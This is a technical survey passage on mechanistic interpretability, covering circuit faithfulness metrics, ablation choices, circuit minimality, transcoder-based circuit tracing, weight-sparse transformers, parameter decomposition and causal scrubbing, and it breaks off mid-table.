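The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how strongly the circuits produce the right answer, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuits' behaviour is from the model's, so 0 is perfect. CMD is the relevant score for an explanation. A method whose circuits had a faithfulness of 1.5 at every size would have a CMD of 0.5, but its CPR of 1.5 would make it look better than a perfect copy of the model. This overshoot can happen when a circuit leaves out components that oppose the right answer, such as the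 negative name-movers.

MIB approximates the integrals using nine circuit sizes between 0.1% and 50% of the edges. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reported the results of an open competition on MIB, scored on hidden test prompts. The best CMD scores for Llama-3.1 8B, the largest model in the benchmark, were as follows.

| Task | Random ranking | Best method |
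|---|---|---|
| Naming the indirect object | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Two-digit arithmetic | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Multiple-choice questions about colours | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| Easy school science questions | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| Hard school science questions | 0.74 | 0.18 |

There was almost no room for improvement on the simpler tasks. One team made small gains on GPT-2 and the smallest Qwen model by averaging the scores from several ranking methods. Another did so by ranking the edges on many resamples of the prompts and discarding edges whose effect kept changing sign. The second method had a CMD of 0.02 for naming the indirect object in GPT-2, compared with 0.03 for EAP-IG, but it did badly on the multiple-choice task in Llama, with 0.45 compared with 0.09 for plain EAP.

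*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compared a new method, JuntaLearner, with MAttr on twelve model-task combinations. CMD averaged about 0.24 for JuntaLearner and 0.92 for MAttr. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot. The circuits in this comparison consisted of whole nodes instead of edges, so the scores aren't comparable with those in the table.

A CMD near zero is also weak evidence that small circuits are faithful, because the integral gives every percentage point of circuit size equal weight. Circuits with up to 5% of the edges, the only ones a person might read, make up just a twentieth of the range. Applying the definition of CMD to Elimadi's measurements of two models, with straight lines between the points, gives about 0.06 for the standard model and 0.04 for the adversarially trained one, which slightly favours the latter. Elimadi instead computed the area under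 the faithfulness curve on a logarithmic scale of size, which gives each doubling equal weight, and the standard model came out ahead, 0.87 to 0.60. Which model has the better circuits can thus depend on how much an analyst cares about small ones.

### The ablation defines the task

Every point on these curves depends on what replaces the missing components. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, found that published circuits' scores were highly sensitive to small changes in the ablation method. With zero ablation, a circuit for naming the indirect object has to include whatever makes the model produce a name instead of a word such as "the". If the missing components' activations are replaced with their averages over similar sentences, those averages already carry the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only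 has to select the right one.

They conclude that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology". If so, the different scores don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. An analyst can choose the ablation that fits the question and compare circuits only under that ablation. It is harder to fix a common test of automated methods, which counts the edges a method's circuit shares with a published one. That count is misleading if the researchers who found the published circuit used a different ablation.

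### Faithfulness on a single input

On a single prompt, faithfulness can fluctuate greatly as the circuit grows. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied circuits that make a verb agree with its subject. They measured unfaithfulness, |1 − faithfulness|, which should fall towards zero. For one sentence, it was 0.267 with 31 edges, then rose to about 80 as the circuit grew.

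Wu and colleagues found that most such extremes come from dividing by a tiny number. Suppose the intact model's preference for the right verb is 1.00 on one sentence and 0.01 on another, and the circuit's is 0.90 and 0.21. The unfaithfulness is 0.1 on the first sentence and 20 on the second, although the circuit is off by only 0.1 and 0.2. Averaging the two scores gives about 10. Wu and colleagues recommend pooling instead, which means adding up the preferences before dividing. The circuit's total is then 1.11 and the model's is 1.01, for an unfaithfulness of 0.1.

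A low score on one sentence can also be luck, because a small circuit may compute something quite different from the model and happen to agree with it there. Adding the right components to such a circuit can make the score worse before it gets better. Averaging over many inputs makes these coincidences less likely, but it also lets errors in opposite directions cancel out. If the model's preference is 1 on each of two sentences and the circuit's is 0 on one and 2 on the other, the pooled score is perfect.

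Averaging doesn't remove every dip, either. In Elimadi's adversarially trained model, faithfulness averaged over 200 prompts was 0.97 with 2,000 edges but 0.92 with 4,000. Wu and colleagues suggest a stricter rule for single inputs, which scores a circuit by the worst result at its size or any larger size. Applying this rule to Elimadi's averages doesn't change the number of edges needed for 90% faithfulness, but it raises the number the adversarially trained model needs for 95% to 8,000, which reduces its advantage over the standard model from eightfold to twofold.

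Different wordings of the same task cause a more serious problem. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each sentence and compared the circuits across sentence patterns. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits for verb agreement formed two groups with almost no edges in common. In one case, they ran the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" on a sentence that began "The teachers the parent". The intact model gave the correct verb form a probability 0.12 higher than the wrong one, but the circuit gave the wrong form a probability 0.22 higher. Training models to have sparse weights didn't clearly solve the problem.

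*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports similar instability on the task of naming the indirect object. When EAP was used to select 5% of GPT-2's edges, a circuit found on plain two-person sentences had a faithfulness of only 0.07 on those sentences. A circuit found on sentences with added filler scored 0.33 on the plain sentences and 0.18 on the sentences with filler.

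Averaging over wordings produces a single circuit and a smoother curve, but that circuit may combine several mechanisms that never work together. Since people can phrase a task in endless ways, Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task. They suggest defining a task as the set of inputs that use the same circuit, though nobody has a reliable way to identify that set in advance. For now, a size-faithfulness curve describes the wordings in the test set, and an analyst who adds new ones may have to start a new circuit instead of extending the old one.

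### Choosing the worse of two circuits

Even with a fixed ablation and many inputs, the wrong circuit can get the better score. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size. They scored each circuit on 100 prompts by the KL divergence between its output distribution and the intact model's. They then measured, on 100 new prompts, how often the circuit gave the model's answer or, in a task about years, a correct answer. A pair counted as misranked if the circuit with the better score did worse on the new prompts.

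They first made circuits by swapping components in and out of published ones, which showed that misranking could occur without any search method. They then collected the circuits that four automated methods found in language models for four tasks, including the naming task. In this test, both the score and the new prompts used resampling, which takes replacement values from other prompts. The score misranked 13% to 24% of the pairs, depending on the method. The misranking remained when they replaced KL divergence with differences in logits or probabilities.

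But under resampling, the mistakes were usually small. On average, the circuit that the score wrongly preferred agreed with the model one to two percentage points less often. Each prompt was run with three sets of replacement values, so for tasks with one answer per prompt, one percentage point is a difference of three runs in 300. Some disagreement between the measures is also expected, because a small shift in probabilities can change the top answer while a larger shift can leave it unchanged.

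Zero ablation produced much larger errors. Among the modified circuits for the task about years, it misranked 53% of pairs, and the circuit it preferred was worse by 26 percentage points on average. Under resampling, the figures for the same circuits were 4% and 1.2 points. However, the test on new prompts always used resampling, so it measures how well each ablation predicts behaviour under resampling, which puts zero ablation at a disadvantage.

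Geng and colleagues attribute the problem to the unnatural inputs that a circuit receives when everything around it has changed. One circuit may perform better on these inputs than another without being closer to what the model normally does. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored the intact model's values on some of the edges outside the circuits. In 96 cases they found a restoration that corrected the ranking, both on the prompts used to find it and on new ones. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the places where outside signals entered was enough, typically a single node's inputs. Trying up to 50 restorations for each pair makes success easier, but requiring the same restoration to work on new prompts rules out most lucky fits.

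A practical safeguard is to judge competing circuits by their behaviour on new prompts as well as by the score that guided the search. This will probably move most points on a curve only slightly if the curve was measured with resampling. With zero ablation, some circuits on the curve could be much worse than rejected circuits of the same size.

### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

The ideal curve would show the smallest circuit that reaches each level of faithfulness. Trying every circuit is infeasible, since even the 156 nodes of GPT-2 Small have about 10⁴⁷ subsets. No method can be fast in every case unless it can also quickly solve minimum hitting set, the classic hard problem of choosing the fewest items that include at least one from each of several overlapping groups.

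The hitting set problem can easily be encoded as a neural network. The network has one active component for each item and, for each group of items, a unit that fires if any of the group's components is active. The output fires only if all these units do. If an analyst may remove components but not units, a circuit reproduces the output if and only if it contains a component from every group, so the smallest faithful circuit is the smallest hitting set. The hitting set problem is NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Trained networks may be much easier to analyse than the worst case, but this isn't guaranteed for every network a general method must handle.

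Researchers can settle for a weaker kind of minimality. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four kinds and illustrates them with a toy network. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six components. Component v₁ computes x₂; v₂ and v₃ both compute x₁; v₄ and v₅ both compute whether x₁ and x₂ differ; and v₆ is always 0. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of components are 1. The duplicates cancel, so the output always equals x₂.

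| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks the circuit | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit is smaller | v₁ |

In the circuit v₁, v₂, v₃, the components v₂ and v₃ cancel, so removing both does no harm. But removing any one component gives wrong answers, so every component seems necessary. On its own, v₁ gives only correct answers. Adding v₂ introduces errors, and then adding v₃ removes them. A curve of faithfulness against size can therefore fall and recover even when every measurement is exact.

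The weaker kinds of minimal circuit take much less computation to find. For a graph with n parts, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in a number of faithfulness tests proportional to log n. Repeatedly trying to remove each remaining part gives a locally minimal circuit after at most about n² tests. For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 Small, the binary search takes roughly 15 tests and repeated removal takes at most about a billion. Neither procedure guarantees a subset-minimal circuit.

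### Circuits with guarantees

The stronger kinds of minimality become achievable if the test of faithfulness is *monotonic*, meaning that adding components to a circuit that passes never makes it fail. Hadad and colleagues prove that a single sweep through the components, removing each one the circuit doesn't need to pass the test, then always produces a subset-minimal circuit.

Ordinary tests on sampled inputs aren't generally monotonic, so a circuit that passes can fail after a component is added. The researchers therefore constructed a monotonic test. A circuit passes if its output stays within a fixed tolerance of the model's for every input in a continuous region and every allowed combination of replacement values outside the circuit. To make the test monotonic, the replacement values have to include all those the model produces in that region, and the test has to allow any mixture of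 values from different inputs. Adding a component to a passing circuit then only removes a source of variation that already kept the output within tolerance, so the larger circuit also passes.

A monotonic test also lets the analyst search for the smallest circuit from the opposite direction. A *blocking set* is a set of components such that any circuit containing none of them fails the test. Every faithful circuit must therefore include at least one component from each blocking set. The smallest set that meets this condition is called a minimum hitting set, and it is the smallest faithful circuit. The analyst lists the small blocking sets and uses a standard solver to find a minimum hitting set for them. The problem is hard in the worst case, but standard solvers often work well on it. The size of the solution is a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. If the solution also passes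 the test, it is the smallest faithful circuit.

Hadad and colleagues tried this approach on small image classifiers, using software that proves properties of neural networks. In one comparison, they looked for circuits that matched the model across all small changes to an image. On networks that recognise handwritten digits, circuits found by testing sampled inputs took about 0.3 seconds and had 12.6 neurons on average, but only 19% of them matched the model across all such changes. Provably reliable circuits took about ten minutes and had 15.8 neurons. Across four kinds of image, the provably reliable circuits were only 2% to 26% larger but took roughly 2,000 to 18,000 times as long to compute, mostly because of the checking.

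A test that is monotonic at every tolerance would also give the size-faithfulness curve the regularity it lacks, because adding components could never increase a circuit's worst error. An analyst could then make a series of nested explanations by finding a circuit at a strict tolerance, relaxing the tolerance, and removing whatever is no longer needed. Each coarser circuit would be subset-minimal and lie inside the finer one. But the analyst would have to find the detailed explanation before the rough one, and verification software can't yet handle state-of-the-art models.

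## Joining explained parts into a whole computation

Delisle and Tan's single-layer splice in Gemma-2-2B added less than 0.1 to the model's loss. But the model has 26 layers, and explaining the whole computation means explaining all of them at once. Suppose the explanation of each layer independently keeps 95% of what matters, and later layers recover none of what is lost. Then 0.95²⁶, or about 26%, survives to the output. For 95% to survive, each layer would have to keep about 99.8%.

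Real layers add their outputs together instead of forming a simple chain, and information can bypass a badly explained layer. Suppose the 26 outputs have equal length and are at right angles to one another, and that no layer affects later ones. If an explanation captures 95% of the variance of each output and its errors are also at right angles, it captures 95% of the variance of the total. If the errors all point in the same direction, their sum has 1.3 times the variance of the total output, so the variance explained is −30%.

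Later layers may be unaffected by an earlier layer's error or may compensate for it, as the backup name-mover heads do in GPT-2. But an imperfect replacement for one layer also passes unfamiliar inputs to the next replacement, which may then perform worse than it did in training. In causal-scrubbing tests of induction heads, which continue repeated text, claims about separate parts scored higher than the same claims combined. Finding out how errors combine in a particular model requires replacing many parts together.

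### Circuit tracing

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, did this for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model from 2024. Their building block is the transcoder. An SAE rewrites an activation, whereas a transcoder reads the input to an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, using a few active features from a large dictionary. In a *cross-layer* transcoder, each feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If aⱼ is the list of feature activations at layer j, the predicted MLP output at layer m is

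ŷₘ = W₁→ₘ a₁ + W₂→ₘ a₂ + … + Wₘ→ₘ aₘ

Training adjusts the features of all layers together to reduce the total squared error, with a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

The *replacement model* uses these predictions in place of every MLP and leaves the attention layers unchanged. For the 18-layer model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and its normalised error was about 11.5%. With this transcoder, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts, and it matched less often with smaller transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the figure for ordinary text could be quite different.

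Since a stand-in that disagrees this often is a poor guide to the original, they correct it separately for each prompt:

1. Run the original model on the prompt, and record its attention patterns and the factors by which it rescales activations.
2. Run the transcoder on the original's activations, and subtract its predictions from the true MLP outputs.
3. Add these differences back as constants, called error nodes, and hold the attention patterns and rescaling factors fixed.

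The resulting *local replacement model* reproduces the original model's output exactly, but this match is not evidence for the explanation, because the error nodes supply whatever the features miss. Error nodes feed into later features but have no inputs, so an analyst tracing the computation backwards has to stop when they reach one.

With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes, each equal to the node's activation times a weight that is constant for the prompt. An *attribution graph* shows these contributions as edges between tokens, features, error nodes and possible outputs. For "36+59=", Haiku's graph had one set of paths that estimated the size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activations of the features for the final 6, the original model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it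 had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. Reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although adding 6 to 6 for the last digit would have given 92. The graph had correctly separated the two calculations, but it didn't fully predict the result of changing one.

### Pruning a graph and scoring it

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale each node's incoming edges to add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these values, A² contains the strengths of all two-step paths, A³ those of all three-step paths, and so on. The sum A + A² + A³ + … gives each node's total influence on every other. They keep just enough of the most influential nodes to account for 80% of the influence on the output, then prune the edges in a similar way. Pruning usually removes about nine-tenths of the nodes.

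Two scores measure how much of a graph runs through features instead of error nodes. The *completeness score* is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or tokens, with more weight on influential nodes. The *replacement score* is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to tokens instead of error nodes. Suppose the output depends on feature A, A on feature B, and B on a token, and the output, A and B each get 10% of their input from error nodes. The completeness score is 90%, but the replacement score is 0.9³, or about 73%, because the 90% shares multiply along the path.

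Longer paths therefore lower the replacement score even if each step is equally well explained. On a prompt about contacting a patent examiner, a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones. But the shorter path may leave out something the model does. In the graph from the separate transcoders, Ameisen and colleagues saw features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other over several layers. A cross-layer feature that writes to all those layers at once hides any such reinforcement.

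If pruned nodes also count as errors, completeness shows how much an analyst gains by reading a larger graph. The scores below are for one prompt that stops partway through an acronym.

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 27 | 0.58 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 236 | 0.87 |

The returns diminish, but each larger graph contains the smaller ones, as with circuits built from a single ranking.

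### What a larger transcoder improves

Averaged over the test prompts, both scores rose with the number of features, but Ameisen and colleagues describe "large but diminishing returns". Switching from separate to cross-layer transcoders helped most. They estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder on one H100, a data-centre chip, would take about 210 hours for 2 million features on Gemma-2-2B and about 3,800 hours for 5 million features on the 9-billion-parameter model.

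Larger transcoders gave a fuller account of what the model did on a prompt, but they were no better at predicting the effects of interventions. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change inside the original model and the local replacement model, and compared how later activations responded. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew in later layers. Larger transcoders predicted the direction of the response slightly less accurately and its size much less accurately, possibly because the local model lacks the original's rescaling step.

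The features also became more specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. They had to group related features by hand to get a readable graph, so some of the effort shifted from the computer to the analyst.

Adding features can't fill every gap in the graphs, because the graphs take the attention patterns as given. One prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with another "Aunt". Its graph traces the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't explain why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part. In the graph for a scrambled request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

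Anthropic's researchers judged that the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, according to notes on the work in Knowledge Atlas. This judgement about usefulness can't be derived from the 50% agreement or from either graph score.

Anthropic released software for making the graphs on open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, then published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a site for exploring model features. Kamath and colleagues (2025) extended the method to attention by tracing which pairs of features make a head attend to a token. But Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025) point out that this tracing usually doesn't give simple attention circuits, because models spread the computation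 over many heads.

### Rewriting a component in words

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into three steps: splitting a network into parts, describing the parts, and testing the descriptions. The replacement and completeness scores assess only the split. A formula computes each feature's activation, so an analyst could mislabel every feature without changing either score. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tests feature descriptions by using them to run part of a model.

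Paulo and Belrose trained a transcoder on the MLP in the sixth layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model. The transcoder had 32,768 features, of which 32 were active at a time. A language model looked at passages that activated each feature and wrote a one-sentence explanation of it. Llama 3 8B, an open model from 2024, read each explanation alongside a new passage and rated how strongly the feature should respond to the last token. Paulo and Belrose rescaled the ratings so that each feature would be active about as often and as strongly as it was in the transcoder. They then kept the 32 highest values and used them in place of the real activations.

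The transcoder alone raised the loss to roughly that of a Pythia snapshot trained on 25% of the data. The loss rose further as Paulo and Belrose replaced more of the features with predictions. When they replaced all of them, the loss matched that of a snapshot trained on 10% to 15% of the data.

Deleting the MLP's entire output did about as much damage. The predictions did only slightly better than assuming that the replaced features were never active, no matter what share of the features they replaced. When they picked features at random instead of starting with the best-explained ones, the predictions did worse than deletion. Nearly all the performance that remained after a partial rewrite came from the features they hadn't replaced, though a plot of loss against the share replaced would have suggested that the rewrite preserved much of the model.

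The main problem was false alarms. A predictor that correctly recognises 99% of inactive features still switches on over 300 per token by mistake, ten times the number that should be active. The explanations averaged about 80%, which means more than 6,000 false alarms per token. Even a predictor that caught every active feature would need about 99.9% accuracy on inactive ones to produce fewer false alarms than correct activations. Rescaling removed many false alarms, but it also switched off features that should have been active.

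Part of the failure may have come from the rescaling. The predictions beat deletion when Paulo and Belrose matched them to the features' actual activity on the test prompts. This matching uses information the explanations don't provide, but the researchers expect more calibration data to have a similar effect. The test had already taken 327 million predictions for a single MLP. A stronger model could probably write better explanations and apply them better, but it couldn't recover a condition that an explanation leaves out.

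### Training models with sparse weights

Parts are easier to join if they have fewer connections, so Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers with few connections. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They trained the models on Python code and chose 20 simple tasks, such as ending a string with the same kind of quotation mark that began it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss when everything outside the circuit was fixed at its average activation.

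At any given task loss, the circuits had about a sixteenth as many edges as those in an ordinary, dense model with the same pretraining loss. Adding edges could make them as accurate as the researchers wanted, so accuracy did not level off early. The circuit for quotation marks needs only 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects a quotation mark and another registers whether it is single or double. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

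Another circuit shows that an explanation of how parts work together can predict new behaviour. The circuit averages a signal for open brackets over all earlier tokens to determine how many brackets should close a list. More tokens dilute this average, so Gao, Rajaram and colleagues expected the model to get the nesting of long lists wrong. The full model and dense models of similar ability both made this mistake.

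Each circuit still explains only one task. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 such connections. To explain the whole model, an analyst would also have to work out what the remaining connections do and whether they interfere with one another.

Sparsity also makes models less capable. With the total parameter count fixed, sparser weights give smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both, but the researchers struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, so the researchers don't expect them to match frontier models.

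They therefore also tried to explain an existing dense model with a sparse one. They trained the sparse model together with maps, called bridges, that translate activations between the two models at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other type. A second test, on colons in Python, had a weaker effect. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

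### Splitting up the weights

Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that larger SAEs describe a model at different resolutions without approaching the most concise account of how it works. Its researchers and others have instead tried to split a trained model's weights into simple parts. An early method from Apollo Research mostly recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks, but it needed a lot of tuning and mixed some mechanisms together. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the memory required, and *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied that method to a toy transformer and to GPT-2 Small. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues decomposed all four layers of a language model with 67 million parameters.

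They write each weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each uvᵀ is a *subcomponent*, which responds to the input along one direction, v, and writes its output along another, u. Δ is a small remainder. A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is for each token. Training requires the output to stay nearly the same when any combination of unimportant subcomponents is partly or fully removed. Some of these combinations come from an adversarial search for those that change the output most.

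This strict condition is meant to ensure that explanations of single inputs fit together. Suppose a network has a single weight of 2, so it doubles its input. An analyst could invent ten components, each with a weight of 2, and assign one to each of ten training inputs. An eleventh component with a weight of −18 would bring the total back to 2. Each of the ten explains its own input perfectly, but running two of them together multiplies the input by 4. In a proper decomposition, the parts that explain one input can run alongside the parts that explain another without changing either answer.

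Bushnaq and colleagues ended up with about 10,000 subcomponents in use, of which 205 mattered for an average token. They measured the loss with different subsets switched on in all four layers. They also found the point in training when the original model had the same loss.

| Subcomponents switched on | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
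| Important ones, and random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Keeping only the subcomponents that matter for each token, in every layer at once, adds 0.23 to the loss. In a comparison that replaced all four MLPs, the method added less loss than transcoders with the same number of active parts. That advantage disappeared when Bushnaq and colleagues trained both methods on the same objectives.

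When the method was given up to eight times as many subcomponents to choose from, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 by a stricter count, and the loss barely changed. Transcoders in the same test used nearly all of their extra features. A larger decomposition therefore seems to avoid feature splitting, but it doesn't improve fidelity. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest ranking the subcomponents by how much accuracy each one adds, so that a single decomposition could provide both short, rough explanations and long, precise ones. They haven't yet trained a version for this purpose.

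One example shows that a rough explanation can be badly incomplete even when further analysis preserves it. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. A search without an adversary found six subcomponents that together raise this to 0.895. Some carry the information that a princess is female, and the others favour a pronoun after "lost". But when an adversary chose how much of the other subcomponents to switch on, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that included the adversary found 150 subcomponents, which gave a probability of 0.443 against the adversary. The original six correspond almost exactly to the strongest paths among the 150, but they explain only why the model favours "her", not how it suppresses other words.

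Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that most published circuits have the same weakness, because the searches that found them had no adversary. Their own decomposition isn't fully robust either. Its KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search and 40 after 320 steps. They argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, because an adversary can exploit random noise in parts that hardly matter. However, they don't know how robust explanations of single inputs must be before they can be combined.

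Splitting the weights helps with attention because a subcomponent can span several heads. In the second layer, two subcomponents account for much of the attention to recent tokens across all the heads that attend to them. A reader commenting on the online announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* worried that the method depends on parts being rarely active, whereas circuits for something like deception might be active much of the time. The reply was that the method found these two subcomponents even though they matter on nearly every token, and that it would struggle only if many circuits in one layer were active almost all the time, because they would then be hard to tell apart.

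## Sharpening a hypothesis under causal scrubbing

A list of a circuit's parts doesn't specify what each part computes. If an analyst claims that an attention head checks whether two brackets match, the head's output should depend only on whether they match. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes how to test many such claims together and get a single score. An analyst can then add detail to a hypothesis and see how the score changes.

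### Swapping whatever should not matter

The post illustrates the method with a small model that takes three numbers. Parts A, B and C feed into part D, which produces the answer. The hypothesis is that A computes whether the first number is greater than 3, B computes whether the second is, and D computes whether at least one of these is true. Under this hypothesis, C and the third number are irrelevant.

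If this is right, A's activations are interchangeable between any two inputs that agree on whether the first number is greater than 3. Causal scrubbing works backwards from the output, making every swap the hypothesis allows. Suppose the original input is (5, 6, 7), for which the correct answer is "yes".

1. Draw a random input for which D should also compute "yes", such as (2, 9, 1).
2. On that input, A should compute "no" and B should compute "yes". Draw a new input for each that agrees, such as (1, 7, 3) for A and (8, 4, 0) for B. Take C's activation from any input at all.
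3. A should use only the first number, so keep the 1 and replace the other two numbers that A receives with those from another random input. Do the same for B, keeping the 4.
4. Run D on the resulting activations, and compute the loss against the original answer.

None of the original numbers remains, and A has changed from "yes" to "no", but the model should still answer "yes" if the hypothesis is correct. Repeating this for many inputs gives an average scrubbed loss, which the researchers convert into loss recovered. Every activation comes from a real input, so it stays within its normal range, but it no longer carries information that the hypothesis leaves out.

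Each path through the model needs its own inputs, so in the worst case the computation grows exponentially with the size of the hypothesis. The most detailed hypothesis in the parenthesis study below combined up to 51 inputs in each run.

### Accuracy and specificity

An analyst can improve a hypothesis's *accuracy* by correcting its description of what a part computes. If A actually checks whether the first number is greater than 4, swapping a 4 for a 9 changes the model's behaviour in a way the original hypothesis didn't predict. Correcting the threshold rules out that swap, so the score should rise.

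A hypothesis becomes more *specific* when it makes more claims, for instance about how A makes the comparison. This permits further swaps inside A. If the added claims are even slightly wrong, the score falls, although the broader hypothesis is as true as before. The least specific hypothesis, which treats a perfect model as a single part that computes the right answer, scores 100% but does not explain how the model works.

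Analysts can also raise the score by adding back a pathway they had dismissed as irrelevant. The hypothesis is then more complete, but it permits fewer swaps, so the test becomes easier to pass.

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* shows that a high score can mean little when a hypothesis is vague. For example, the hypothesis that one part of a program sorts a list passes whichever sorting algorithm the program uses. Two algorithms that agree on every test input can still behave differently on others, so the post warns that an interpretation is "only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it". Splitting the part into the steps of one particular algorithm would allow the test to distinguish between algorithms.

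The same post reports a test of whether the score tracks accuracy, using a program known to add four digits in a fixed order. The test treated each of the 24 possible orders as a hypothesis. Orders that amount to the same computation had about the same scrubbed loss, and the loss rose with the number of steps the hypothesis got wrong.

### Induction heads

Redwood Research's first case study examined two induction heads in the second layer of a two-layer language model with eight attention heads per layer and no MLPs. Suppose a text contains "Mr. Dursley", split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". When "Mrs. Durs" appears later, an induction head finds the earlier "urs", attends to the token after it, and predicts "ley".

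In the textbook account, a head in the first layer copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "ley" contains the information that "urs" came before. The induction head's query, formed from the current "urs", matches the key at that position. The head then copies the value at that position, which comes from "ley" itself, to the output.

The team tested this on web text, at tokens where repeating an earlier sequence is often a good guess. The intact model had a loss of 0.160. Replacing the induction heads' outputs with their outputs on other text raised the loss to 0.213. The scores below are fractions of this 0.053 gap.

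| Hypothesis | Query alone | Key alone | Value alone | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Replaces three of those heads with a simple rule, and approximates the fourth | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
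| Adds exceptions for the fourth head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The first refinement is that first-layer heads often attend partly to the current token, which changes its vector in a predictable way. The next is that an induction head may match a longer stretch of text, such as "D" and "urs" together. The researchers then found three first-layer heads that attend to every earlier copy of the current token. Leaving these three heads and the previous-token head intact brought the score to 91%.

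But most of the rise from 35% to 91% came from letting more information through. The team was dissatisfied with the 91% hypothesis because it doesn't explain how the four intact heads choose where to attend. Their next version treated three of the heads as if they attended only to the current token. This works because attending to another copy of the same token in the first layer gives the same output. The score fell to 86%, but the explanation was better because it replaced three unexplained heads with a one-sentence rule. The last version listed some cases where the previous-token head attends elsewhere, such as after a quotation mark or the word "a".

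In every row of the table, the combined score is within about one percentage point of the product of the three separate scores. For the textbook account, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is 0.36, compared with a measured 0.35. One might expect this if the prediction needs the query, key and value all to work, and if they fail independently. The pattern comes from one small model and may not hold elsewhere. Where it does, a combined score of 95% requires about 98% on each part, and improving one part raises the combined score more when the other two are already good. Raising the query score from 51% to 76% adds 18 points to the product if the key and value are at 79% and 90%, but 24 points if both are at 97%.

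### The parenthesis checker

The second case study used a three-layer transformer that decides whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. A string is balanced if it has as many opening parentheses as closing ones and if, reading from right to left, the opening ones never outnumber the closing ones. The team hypothesised that two heads check the first condition, a third head checks the second, and the model combines their results.

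| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
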